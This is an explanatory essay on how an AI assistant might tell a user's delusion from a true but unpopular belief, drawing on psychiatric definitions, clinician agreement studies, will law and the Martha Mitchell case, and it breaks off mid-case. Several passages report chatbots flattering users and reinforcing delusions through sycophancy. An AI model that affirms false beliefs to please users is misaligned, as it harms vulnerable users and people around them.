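# Can an AI distinguish a user's delusion from an unpopular but true belief?

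## The question and what an assistant has to go on

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers written messages. Some users believe that strangers are following them, that an employer is hiding a crime, or that they have made a great discovery. Some of these users have a delusion, which psychiatrists currently define as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. Others have made an ordinary mistake, and some are right even though hardly anyone agrees with them. The assistant has to decide how to treat what they report, usually with little more than their own words to go on.

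An assistant could receive any of these three invented messages. A nurse writes that her hospital is leaving deaths out of its figures, and that since she asked about it, a grey car has followed her home on three evenings. A man writes that the neighbours behind his bedroom wall are beaming signals into his flat, and that the signals get stronger when he lies down. An amateur writes that he has proved a famous conjecture in mathematics, attaches eleven pages, and adds that two professors have ignored his emails.

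The nurse could be the kind of whistleblower colleagues call deluded until the facts come out. Her persecutory belief (a belief, true or false, that others are watching, harassing or plotting to harm one) could also be false, and she might then write exactly the same message, including the detail about the grey car. Her message is harder to judge because it makes two claims, and the missing deaths may be real while the car belongs to somebody who lives on her street.

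The man who says his neighbours are beaming something at him is probably deluded, as most readers will have concluded, but he may be noticing something real. He could be hearing the hum of a heat pump and explaining it wrongly. Routers next door do send radio signals through the wall, and some people do aim noise at neighbours they dislike. "Beaming" is his explanation of what he notices, and an assistant cannot infer from it what is in the room.

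Mathematicians have long experience of false proofs from strangers, but an amateur can bring a correct proof that is badly written, and a false proof can have an expert committee's backing. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a 60-year-old problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős in a single prompt and got back a correct proof, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician who had tried the same problem, called the raw output "actually quite poor", and experts had to work to extract the idea. By contrast, Kumar Eswaran's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had official support. Fabricius (2021), in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, told an online forum of mathematicians that an Indian expert committee had found the proof correct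 after a year-long open review. A quarter of an hour later, one of them replied that, as far as he understood, the error had been well known for years.

### What the assistant is, and what reaches it

The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model completes the sentence more or less at random. After millions of such sentences, it produces likely words. Several words would fit, so the model chooses partly by chance, and the same question can get different answers. If the nurse sent her message twice, she could get advice on reporting the hospital the first time and a suggestion to see a doctor the second.

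A model with only this training continues a text and does not reliably answer it. OpenAI (2023) described the next stage, in which people write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer that people rated highly. This stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model usable. It also gives some reason to expect trouble with the three messages, since people may well give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the truth.

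The assistant has the conversation so far. Some assistants also keep a memory of earlier conversations, many accept photographs and documents, and many can search the web. Apart from the search results, the user chooses all of this material. The man can upload a picture of his bedroom wall, but the assistant can't check what is on the other side. It normally has no access to his relatives or his medical records, and it can't ring his doctor to ask whether he was like this last year.

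The model's knowledge is also out of date. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that models may not know about anything after their knowledge cutoff, the date when their reliable knowledge from training ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model the company released on June 9 of that year, so the cutoff was already about five months old at release.

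This can make a true report look delusional. Three days after that release, Anthropic suspended access to the model to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. A user who said in July that the government had forced the company to take the model offline would have been right, but would have sounded like a conspiracy theorist to a model that had learned nothing since January. Anthropic addressed this by adding the events to the model's standing instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. The instructions tell Claude not to deny the suspension and state that it knows of these events "only from this notice", but it receives no similar notice about events at the nurse's hospital.

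The amateur faces the same difficulty. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day. If a user repeats the headline of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) to a model with a January cutoff and no web search, the model has good reason to treat the message like Eswaran's. A search would correct the mistake in seconds, but not every assistant can run one. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organisation's administrator can disable the tool.

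### What a psychiatrist has

Telling a delusion from a fringe idea is not easy for psychiatrists either. Ragy Girgis, a professor of clinical psychiatry at Columbia University, said in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that this is part of why psychiatrists spend three or four years in residency, and specialists several more. Much of what they learn in residency is how to use evidence that an assistant never receives.

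Clinicians get some of their evidence by looking at the person. The psychiatrist Michael First, in *Initial Psychiatric Assessment*, tells them to notice whether a patient paces the room while denying any anxiety, whether the speech is fast and loud (as it may be in mania) or slow and soft, and whether there is a tremor, a drooping face or a smell of alcohol. They should also ask whether a general medical condition or its treatment is producing the symptoms. This could matter a great deal for the man with the neighbours, because fever, drugs and lack of sleep can all bring on psychosis, of which delusions are one symptom. A man who has been awake for four days can still type a message that looks calm.

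Much of the remaining information comes from other people. The American Psychiatric Association's *Practice Guidelines for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Third Edition*, points clinicians to earlier medical records, prescription databases, other treating clinicians, and the patient's family and friends, who can describe what the patient was like before and when the change began. The nurse's sister might report that this has happened twice before, or that she has seen the car too. The association's earlier *Practice Guideline for the Psychiatric Evaluation of Adults, Second Edition* (2006), describes such informants as especially important in emergencies with agitated or psychotic patients, when the clinician needs to find out how accurate the reported history is. A psychiatrist can listen to a relative without disclosing anything about the patient.

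The 2006 guideline also describes a general evaluation as time intensive and allows for several meetings. Even an emergency evaluation may take more than several hours.

It is unclear how much all this improves the judgement. In the third edition of its guideline, the association rates the research evidence for reviewing a patient's symptoms and history as low, and reports that no prospective study has tested whether doing so makes diagnosis more accurate. It bases the recommendation on expert consensus. An assistant that works without these things very probably judges worse, but the guideline doesn't show how much worse.

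Psychiatrists can also read a patient's conversations with an assistant, but the assistant has no access to the psychiatrist's account. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people that year for psychosis after excessive time chatting with AI. Most of them showed him the transcripts. In the other cases, the family told him that the patient had used AI to develop a deeply held theory.

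An assistant does have one advantage over a clinician. A long conversation can hold thousands of messages, which is more of a person's own words than a clinician hears in an interview, and the assistant has them all in writing. But it may not be able to connect them. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT the same question about an ache or pain 20 times a day. Each time she gets a sensible, reassuring answer. The problem is that she keeps asking. A friend would soon notice this, but an assistant without memory can't if each question comes in a new conversation.

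### Two ways to be wrong

An assistant can fail these people by confirming a false belief (false endorsement) or by treating a true belief as false or as a symptom (false dismissal).

Endorsing a false belief hurts the believer first. Girgis thinks the more common case is probably someone who already has a psychotic disorder, becomes convinced while using a chatbot that they should stop their medication, and relapses. In the cases that get more attention, the chatbot reinforces an unusual idea until the person no longer doubts it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* is about people whose grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas ChatGPT affirmed. Endorsement can also harm other people, starting with the neighbours if the man acts on his belief. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gives an example in the Harvard Gazette's *What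 to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). In 2021 a British teenager broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and court records later showed that a language model had reinforced his claim to be an assassin.

False dismissal hurts the person who was right, and often people who never took part in the conversation. If the nurse's figures are correct and the assistant talks her out of them, the hospital's next patients are harmed. If somebody really is tormenting the man through the wall, he loses another week's sleep and learns not to mention it again. The amateur is harmed least, since his proof is still correct and he can show it to someone else. People with a psychiatric diagnosis are especially vulnerable, because a true complaint can easily be attributed to the diagnosis, as when a man with schizophrenia correctly says that his landlord is trying to force him out.

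The harm from false endorsement is much easier to see than the harm from false dismissal. False endorsement leaves transcripts, hospital admissions and lawsuits, and Girgis says that media reports and lawsuits are almost the only evidence so far. A person whom an assistant has wrongly dismissed usually just closes the chat. So false dismissal is probably underrepresented in the public record, though nobody knows by how much.

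"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for cases in which people develop delusions, or sink deeper into existing ones, in association with heavy chatbot use. Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news but did not get one. He complains that people now apply the label to any case that involves AI. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because the chatbot use may be a symptom rather than a cause, like the frequent showers that one of his patients with bipolar disorder takes when a manic episode begins.

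### Three questions that get merged

Much of the confusion about what an assistant should do comes from failing to separate whether the claim is true, whether the person is unwell, and what the assistant should say now.

The answers to the first two questions can combine in any way. The nurse may be well and right, or well and wrong because she misread a table in which the hospital counts deaths after transfer separately. She may also be ill and wrong, or ill and right if she found a real cover-up, stopped sleeping over it, and began to see the grey car everywhere. In that last case, an assistant that correctly recognizes her illness and concludes that the deaths are imaginary has made a false dismissal. The two questions also require different evidence. Examining the nurse and talking to her sister would reveal a lot about her but very little about the hospital's mortality figures, which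 a psychiatrist doesn't have either. By contrast, a competent reader can check the amateur's eleven-page proof without knowing anything about his state of mind, and it may be valid even if he wrote it in the middle of a manic episode.

What the assistant should say now depends on both answers, but it can reply before it has them. Asked for an ideal response, Girgis suggested that the chatbot say it is hard for it to confirm such things, add that it might be good to seek help, and give some numbers to call. That seems a decent reply to the person he had in mind, who claims to be the Messiah. The same reply to the nurse would honestly say that her claim is hard to confirm, but would then address only her health. If she is right, she needs the number of a regulator. If the man with the neighbours adds that he is going next door tonight with a hammer, the assistant has to try to keep him at home,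 whether or not he is right about them.

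## What psychiatrists mean by a delusion

Psychiatrists currently define a delusion as a fixed belief. The definition does not require the belief to be false, although most people would put that first. Doctors treated falsity as essential for centuries, and the profession has only partly abandoned that view. An assistant using the old definition has to find out whether the nurse is right about the hospital before it can call her deluded, whereas one using the current definition has to find out how she holds her belief.

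### From Jaspers to the current manuals

Karl Jaspers, a German psychiatrist and philosopher, listed three marks of a delusion in his *General Psychopathology* of 1913: the patient holds the belief with extraordinary conviction, no experience or counter-argument changes it (incorrigibility), and its content is impossible. Textbooks have repeated the list ever since, often as though Jaspers had meant it as a definition. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009), in *Understanding delusions*, point out that he called these marks merely "external characteristics" and thought it superficial to stop there. To show why the marks are not enough, they describe two politicians with opposite views who are both certain, ignore each other's arguments and think each other's position impossible, though neither is deluded.

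Jaspers cared more about where a belief came from. Normal beliefs develop understandably from a person's character and life, and so do overvalued ideas, the strong, preoccupying beliefs that psychiatrists do not class as delusions. What he called a delusion-like idea also makes sense once one knows that the person was, for example, hearing voices or severely depressed. A primary delusion, the only kind he considered a delusion proper, has no such history. The person experiences its meaning directly, without reasoning towards it. If the man with the neighbours heard voices at night and concluded that someone was transmitting them, he would have a delusion-like idea. If he saw a neighbour draw a curtain and knew at that moment that the signals had begun, he would have a primary delusion. To tell these apart, a psychiatrist has to enter into the patient's experience through empathy, which is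 hard to put into a checklist.

Diagnostic manuals mostly kept Jaspers's checklist. The fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM, 1994) defined a delusion as a false belief, based on a wrong inference about external reality, that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* (Rodrigues and Banzato, 2010) labels the parts of this definition falsity, conviction and incorrigibility. These are Jaspers's criteria with "impossible" softened to "false". The DSM definition also exempted beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept.

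DSM-5 (2013) dropped the word "false" from the opening of its chapter on psychosis. The psychologist Vaughan Bell thought this might start "a quiet revolution in psychiatry", according to The Dish's *Redefining “Delusion”* (2013), because psychiatrists would no longer have to decide whether a patient's belief was false. But the editors kept the old definition in the glossary. Pierre (2020), in *Forensic Psychiatry versus the Varieties of Delusion-Like Belief*, quotes it from page 819, where it still begins "A false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality". Writers who cite "the DSM-5 definition" therefore contradict one another even when they quote the book correctly. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) uses both wordings.

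*I was trying to save the world* (Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) quotes the revised edition, DSM-5-TR (2022), which keeps the phrase "fixed beliefs". The same wording appears in the manual's chapter on psychosis, *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders* (2023), in a copy that a party filed in a US court. The chapter is not quite consistent either about whether a delusion has to be false. Its example of a non-bizarre delusion is the belief that one is under police surveillance "despite a lack of convincing evidence", which depends on the patient's evidence rather than on whether the police are watching. But a few lines earlier, it says that a person with an erotomanic delusion "believes falsely" that somebody loves them.

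A third definition comes from ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification. CISMeF's *Delusion*, an entry in a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, gives it as a belief that is "demonstrably untrue or not shared by others", that in most cases rests on a faulty inference, and that experience or contrary evidence changes only briefly, if at all. The "or" is worrying because it lets the definition cover true beliefs that no one else shares. A mathematician with a correct proof that no one else yet accepts holds such a belief, and he will rightly refuse to give it up. Only the part about faulty inference could exclude him, and it applies only "usually". No sensible psychiatrist would diagnose him on this basis, but a program that applied the definition literally might.

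Older usage also survives in practice. Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a clinical reference, still has "fixed, false, and idiosyncratic".

### A delusion can be true

Jaspers himself supplied the standard objection to requiring that a delusion be false. A pathologically jealous man is convinced that his wife is unfaithful, and she is in fact having an affair. Kiran and Chaudhury say he is right for the wrong reasons and still deluded. Suppose he infers the affair from the order in which she hangs the towels. She would hang them in some order even if she were faithful, so he would have been convinced either way. Rodrigues and Banzato describe a similar case, in which a man firmly believes that the authorities are secretly watching him and finds proof in every trivial event of the day. By coincidence, he really is under investigation, but Rodrigues and Banzato still think his belief is obviously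 delusional.

It is obvious partly because they have stipulated both facts. A psychiatrist who learns that the police really were watching has to reconsider whether some of those trivial events were signs of surveillance, since people who are being watched do sometimes notice the same car twice. A psychiatrist who never learns about the investigation may record an accurate report as a symptom, a mistake known as the Martha Mitchell effect. So true delusions exist, but they are much easier to describe than to identify with certainty in practice.

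Hopkins Guides advises caution about classifying beliefs as delusions when nobody can know with reasonable certainty whether they are true, as with religious beliefs. Whether a patient is under secret surveillance can be known, but a doctor who asks the police won't get a useful answer.

Dropping falsity from the definition means psychiatrists don't have to investigate whether a belief is true, but it also limits what a diagnosis can tell anyone else. If the nurse tells an assistant that her psychiatrist thinks she is delusional, that is relevant to how far the assistant should trust her reasoning, but under the chapter's wording it doesn't show whether she is right about the missing deaths.

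### Holding firm against the evidence

If a delusion doesn't have to be false, its definition depends mostly on incorrigibility, the belief's resistance to contrary evidence. In one extreme case, Bortolotti and Miyazono describe a young woman with the Cotard delusion, the belief that one is dead. She agreed that dead people do not usually move or talk and that she was moving and talking, but she still believed she was dead. In another case, a woman was sure that a certain man intended to propose to her. He told her on the telephone that he didn't love her and could barely remember who she was, but she still expected the proposal.

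But some patients are less firm. Rodrigues and Banzato mention one who believed he had a key role in a galactic war but was never entirely certain of it. Another patient had believed for two years that someone was filming everything she did, and medication had not helped. After her family worked hard to prove her wrong, she conceded that it could not be happening, although she still felt it was.

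People who are not patients also hold some beliefs firmly. Bortolotti and Miyazono write that prejudices, superstitions, religious beliefs, scientists' commitment to their own theories, and people's opinions of their own talents routinely survive contrary evidence. They take this as a reason to think that delusions are like other beliefs, at least in this respect. It is also a reason not to diagnose anyone from stubbornness alone.

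A further difficulty, and a more important one for an assistant, is that a belief can only resist conflicting evidence if somebody has produced some. The nurse's hospital denies hiding deaths, but it would also deny it if it were hiding them, so her refusal to accept the denial isn't evidence about whether she is deluded. If she is right, she ought to hold firm against a bad rebuttal like this one. An assistant that tells her such cover-ups are rare has given her a reason to be careful, but no evidence about this hospital. A real test would be a document listing the deaths she thought were missing. If she reads it, finds every name there, and decides that the hospital forged it overnight because it knew she was coming, then her belief is beginning to look fixed. An assistant couldn't learn this from her first message.

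Some researchers have tried to fix the definition. Lancellotta and Bortolotti (2019), in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?*, quote one by McKay, Langdon and Coltheart, under which a person is deluded if the firmness of the belief is "utterly unwarranted by the evidence at hand" and it endangers their daily functioning. The first half is an improvement because it compares the conviction with the evidence, so the two politicians would be judged on their arguments. The second half is less useful here. The DSM's criteria for delusional disorder describe people whose functioning is not markedly impaired apart from the delusion's effects, while a whistleblower who is right about everything may lose her job and have trouble sleeping.

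### How many other people have to agree

The exemption for shared beliefs is meant to keep clinicians from mistaking the ordinary beliefs of other cultures for delusions. The DSM chapter mentions belief in the evil eye and in illness caused by curses. Someone who learned about the evil eye from her grandmother acquired that belief the way most people acquire most beliefs. The chapter also warns that fears following torture, political violence or discrimination can look like persecutory delusions, and it warns about interpreters' renderings of unfamiliar metaphors. ICD-11 takes the same approach to religion. Find-A-Code's *MB26.08 Religious delusion* (2024) reproduces its wording, which defines a religious delusion as one that other members of the person's group "do not accept as possible".

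Whether others share a belief is therefore evidence of where it came from. But the manuals use it to decide the diagnosis, which then depends on how many people agree. Pierre argues that "unshareability" has become the modern substitute for falsity. In his example, a man who believes that God speaks to people will easily find others who agree, whereas a man who believes that God has appointed him the Messiah probably won't. No manual specifies how large a group has to be before its belief counts as normal.

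The internet has made this much worse. Pierre describes "gang stalking", the belief of self-described "targeted individuals" that organised groups are watching them, harassing them and controlling their minds. He thinks these beliefs, taken individually, are textbook paranoid delusions, but the believers have met online and confirm one another's accounts. If the man with the neighbours joins such a forum, he will have a subculture that accepts his belief within a day, even though nothing about his neighbours has changed.

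By contrast, the first person to notice something true has no supporters yet. When the nurse begins to suspect the figures, nobody agrees with her because nobody else has looked. An assistant that used the exemption to judge truth would favour the man over her just when she most needs a hearing. It would be lenient towards popular errors and harsh towards early discoveries. Psychiatrists need the exemption to avoid diagnosing an entire community, but it provides no evidence about what is happening in a hospital or a router.

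Communities can also recognise an unusual experience without endorsing what the person concludes from it. Solomonova and colleagues quote a nineteenth-century Tibetan Buddhist text that lists, among the passing effects of concentration practice, angry paranoid thoughts that everyone is gossiping about the meditator. The text treats these thoughts as something that goes wrong in meditation. Asking only whether the meditator's culture "accepts" such beliefs would miss the difference between recognising them and endorsing them.

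### True or false, soundly or unsoundly held

Most of these difficulties come from confusing whether a claim is true with how the person holds it. Here, a person holds a belief soundly if their reasons bear on whether it is true and good contrary evidence would make them less sure of it. A true belief can be held soundly or unsoundly, and so can a false one.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
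|---|---|---|
| The person holds it soundly | The nurse compares the ward's records with the published figures and finds that deaths are missing. She would drop the claim if someone showed her where they had gone. | The nurse makes the same comparison, not knowing that the hospital lists deaths after transfer separately. A colleague shows her the list and she drops the claim. |
| The person holds it unsoundly | The jealous husband infers an affair from the order of the towels. His wife is having one. | The man with the neighbours searches for a transmitter, finds none, and concludes that they have hidden it well. They have no transmitter. |

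DSM-IV and the DSM-5 glossary put delusions in the bottom right-hand cell. The newer chapter puts them anywhere in the bottom row, so a delusion can be true. In both versions, some beliefs in the bottom row are not delusions, since many healthy people have political opinions that belong there.

The two nurses in the top row could send an assistant the same message word for word. They reason equally well and differ only in the list of transferred patients, so good reasoning doesn't guarantee a true belief. The husband reasons badly, but his case shows that a badly reasoned belief can still be true, and an assistant can easily make a mistake here. If it tells him that his wife is faithful because the towels prove nothing, it makes a false dismissal, even though it is right about the towels. It could instead tell him that the towels don't show whether she is faithful, which is correct in both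 columns.

The table's rows are a simplification, because soundness comes in degrees and one message can belong in two cells. The nurse, for example, may hold her claim about the deaths soundly and her claim about the grey car unsoundly.

### Overvalued ideas, conspiracy theories and plain error

Plain error is the easiest to distinguish from delusion. The nurse in the top right-hand cell made a reasonable inference from incomplete information and corrected it. Even if it had taken a week and three emails to persuade her, this would still have been an error rather than a delusion, since people dislike being wrong.

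Overvalued ideas are harder to define, because psychiatrists have used the term in opposite senses. Carl Wernicke, the German psychiatrist who introduced it, used it for an emotionally charged belief that others might well share. The DSM applies it to an unreasonable belief that the person's culture does not share and that the person can admit may be wrong. Rahman (2018), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, calls the second definition "the exact opposite" of the first. Wernicke's sense is more helpful here, together with Jaspers's point that such an idea can be understood from the person's life. A man who believes his father died because of a hospital's mistake, and who has spent ten years and his savings pursuing the case in court, may have an overvalued idea and still be right about the mistake.

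Psychiatrists may not be able to draw this line firmly. Kiran and Chaudhury report that the psychiatrist Walker suspected the diagnosis often comes first, with doctors calling a belief "delusion-like" if they intend to diagnose psychosis and "overvalued" if they don't.

In the trial of Anders Breivik, who murdered dozens of people in Norway in 2011, the first team of examiners judged that he had delusions as part of schizophrenia. A second team found him legally responsible, and the court accepted that he shared extremist views with other right-wing groups. Rahman thinks the first team was wrong and proposes the term "extreme overvalued belief" for beliefs of this kind. Pierre disagrees, because Breivik also claimed to be commander of the Knights Templar and the future regent of Norway, and there was no sign that anyone else believed this. He argues that a person can have a private delusion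 within a shared ideology, so the fact that others share the ideology doesn't show that the person's other beliefs aren't delusional. Pierre's argument seems stronger, at least logically, because the exemption for shared beliefs covers only the parts of a belief that other people actually hold.

Rahman and colleagues later reported near-perfect agreement among clinicians who sorted twelve written cases into delusions, obsessions and extreme overvalued beliefs. Pierre found this unconvincing because the cases contained strong hints. The characters with delusions also heard voices or were disorganised, and those with overvalued beliefs clearly shared them with other people. A user's message to an AI assistant may contain no such hints.

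Conspiracy theories are often false and hard to dislodge, but they are too common to count as a symptom. Pierre's *Integrating Non-Psychiatric Models of Delusion-Like Beliefs into Forensic Psychiatric Assessment* (2019) cites a nationally representative survey in which half of the US population believed at least one. Conspiracy theories usually concern public events and come from other people, while a delusion tends to centre on the believer. A typical conspiracy theory is "the government is hiding something about vaccines", while a typical delusion is "the government has put something in *my* vaccine". This is only a rough guide, because governments have singled some people out. Bizarre content is no better a guide. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* says nothing could be more bizarre than the theory that leading Democrats are Satan-worshipping cannibals, and concludes that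 bizarre content may indicate pathology but cannot be what makes a belief pathological.

### Odd beliefs among healthy people

Healthy people often report beliefs that resemble delusions, which suggests that delusions are not entirely unlike ordinary beliefs. Researchers usually measure these beliefs with the Peters Delusions Inventory, which the psychologist Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues built from the themes of a standard psychiatric interview. As *The neurobiology of schizotypy* explains, the inventory's 21 questions begin with softening phrases such as "Do you ever feel as if". Anyone who answers yes then rates, on five-point scales, how distressing the belief is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are. Peters's motto was "It is not what you believe but how you believe it", and the results have tended to support this. Distress distinguishes healthy people's odd beliefs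 from patients' delusions better than the number of odd beliefs does.

Estimates of how common such beliefs are depend heavily on the question asked. Pierre's 2019 review found rates of delusions and similar beliefs between 1.3 and 91 percent in samples of the general population. It also cites 47 percent for paranoid ideas and 66 to 79 percent for paranormal beliefs. Solomonova and colleagues cite a review that gives 10 to 30 percent for delusional ideas in people who are not patients. The range in Pierre's review is too wide for the surveys to be measuring the same thing. Questions phrased with "as if" pick up many passing feelings that nobody would act on, and the surveys do not usually establish whether a person who feels watched is being watched. Still, even the lower figures in the review that Solomonova and colleagues cite are far too high for everyone counted to be ill.

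An assistant with millions of users will therefore receive many strange statements from people who are well. Distress helps somewhat in identifying who needs care, but it doesn't help in judging whether their beliefs are true, because a woman whose former partner really is stalking her will score high on all three scales.

### How well clinicians agree

Psychiatrists could still manage with an imperfect definition if they recognised delusions consistently. Researchers usually measure this with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

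kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two psychiatrists each label half of 100 patients' delusions "bizarre". By chance, they would agree on about 50 patients. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.52. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

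Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006) collected the available studies in *Diagnosing delusions*. The mean kappa was 0.69 for delusions in general, which is substantial, though the studies varied widely, and 0.52 for bizarre delusions. Several of the better results came from raters who had trained or worked together. In one study, they had met weekly for a year and a half to discuss their ratings. Without the flawed studies, the mean for bizarre delusions fell to 0.39, equivalent to agreeing on about 70 patients in the example above.

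In *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions*, Spitzer and colleagues (1993) had twelve raters judge 180 patients' delusions. Agreement (kappa) was 0.64, 0.65 and 0.45 for the three definitions, but the raters were the researchers themselves or their associates. In *Interrater Reliability of Ratings of Delusions and Bizarre Delusions*, Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995) gave 30 case descriptions of the same kind to fifty randomly selected psychiatrists, and kappa was between 0.38 and 0.43. The second result is probably closer to the agreement between psychiatrists who don't know each other in ordinary practice. It is also closer to an AI assistant's position, because those psychiatrists had only written descriptions to go on.

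Bell and colleagues recommended that psychiatrists reject the concept of a bizarre delusion until someone could show a reliable way of diagnosing it. DSM-5 kept the concept but gave it less weight. Earlier editions had allowed a single bizarre delusion to count heavily towards a diagnosis of schizophrenia, but under the new criteria one delusion is not enough, "however bizarre", as PsychiatryOnline summarises the change. The chapter's example of a bizarre delusion is the belief that a stranger's organs have replaced one's own without leaving a scar. ICD-11 also keeps the category, defining it as a delusion about something "physically impossible within the person's cultural context", according to CISMeF's *Bizarre delusion*. Signals through a bedroom wall are physically possible, so the delusion of the man with the neighbours would not qualify, though it would if he added that the signals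 were putting thoughts into his head.

Even the encouraging kappa of 0.69 measures only how well clinicians agree with one another, not whether they are right. Two clinicians can agree that a man is deluded in believing the police are watching him when the police really are watching him.

### The test in the law of wills

Judges in common-law countries have had to decide similar questions about wills, because an "insane delusion" can invalidate a will, or just the part that the delusion caused. The idea goes back to *Dew v. Clark*, an English case of 1826, in which a father had disinherited his daughter because he believed she was the devil incarnate. The court set the will aside even though it found his mind normal in every other respect. In this tradition, an insane delusion is a false belief that a person clings to against all reason and evidence. A mere mistake is a false belief that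 the person would have given up on hearing the truth, and courts will not usually rewrite a will to correct one.

The main test is whether the belief had any rational basis. In 1948 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma considered the will of a man named Robertson, who had declared that he had no children when two were alive. It held that he had "no rational basis whatsoever" for this and was suffering from an insane delusion. The standard is deliberately hard to meet, so a belief with weak support can fall short of an insane delusion even if nearly everyone would reject it. The nurse who misread the table would not meet the standard, and many conspiracy theorists might not either.

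The legal test also differs from the newer psychiatric wording because it still requires the belief to be false. If the jealous husband cut his unfaithful wife out of his will, a psychiatrist could call him deluded, but a court that knew of the affair would have trouble finding the false belief that the test requires.

Shared opinion still affects what counts as a delusion. In *Addington v. Wilson* (1854), the Indiana Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had disinherited his daughters because he thought they were witches. It held that this belief alone did not make him incapable of making a will. The judges reasoned that eminent jurists and churchmen had affirmed that witchcraft was possible, and nobody called them insane. The court in effect applied the cultural exemption, but relied on the views of respected authorities rather than the number of people who shared the belief.

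But a court hears from both parties. In *Dew v. Clark* the daughter could bring evidence of her good character and of her father's false statements about how he had treated her. An assistant advising the father when he made the will in 1818 would have had only his account of her.

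## People called deluded who were right, and claims still disputed

Some people who told the truth have become psychiatric patients because nobody checked their claims. In 1988 the psychologist Brendan Maher named this mistake the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general.

Maher thought that deluded people mostly reason normally, but about strange experiences, so faulty logic isn't a reliable sign of delusion. Clinicians often call a belief delusional just because it seems implausible, and Maher complained that they judge plausibility by common sense rather than by gathering evidence. Bell, Halligan and Ellis took up the point in *Beliefs about delusions* (2003). They blamed a "failure or inability to verify whether the events have actually taken place", and gave as examples pursuit by gangsters, police surveillance and a spouse's affair. These are also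 common subjects of delusions, so a clinician can't tell true reports from false ones by topic.

It is fair to judge listeners by what they could have found out at the time. A doctor who could ring a patient's bank to check a claim and doesn't bother deserves more blame than an AI assistant, which usually has no way to check.

### Martha Mitchell

In 1972 John Mitchell was running Nixon's re-election campaign, and his wife told reporters that the campaign was using "dirty tricks". She often rang journalists in the evening, after a drink, to tell them things she had overheard or read in her husband's papers. That June, while the couple were in California, burglars broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. John Mitchell denied that the campaign was involved and flew home. He left a security agent, Steve King, to keep the news from her, but she got hold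 of a newspaper. One of the arrested men was James McCord, the campaign's security director, who had also been her daughter's bodyguard.

On June 22 Mitchell telephoned Helen Thomas, a reporter for United Press International. Thomas heard her say "You just get away" before the call ended. The hotel operator told Thomas that Mrs Mitchell was "indisposed", and her husband said she got "a little upset about politics". Mitchell later said that King had pulled the cord from the wall, that several men had kept her prisoner, and that a doctor had injected her with a tranquilliser. A crime reporter who tracked her down a few days after the call saw heavy bruises on her arms.

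Martha Mitchell's reputation for being unstable came mostly from Nixon's aides. They told the press that she had a drinking problem, which was true, and hinted that she was recovering in a psychiatric hospital. Major newspapers ran her story as human interest. Her case gave the Martha Mitchell effect its name, but it is a poor example of a clinician's error because the people who judged her unstable had something to hide.

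The campaign's guilt is much better established than the details of Martha Mitchell's captivity. In January 1975 a jury convicted John Mitchell of conspiracy, perjury and obstruction of justice. The next month McCord, by then a convicted burglar, said that she had been "basically kidnapped", but he had been on the other side of the country that week. King denies the claim and never faced charges.

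A careful newspaper reader in the summer of 1972 could have known about McCord's job and the interrupted call, and noticed that the man explaining the call away ran the organisation under suspicion. This evidence didn't prove that the campaign had ordered the burglary, but drinking couldn't explain all of it.

### Gustl Mollath

Gustl Mollath, who had run a car workshop in Nuremberg, accused his wife and other employees of HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank, of moving customers' untaxed money to Switzerland. Their marriage was breaking up, and she accused him of beating her. Prosecutors found his 2003 complaint too general to pursue. He later brought 106 pages to his trial and also had documents and handwritten notes about Swiss accounts.

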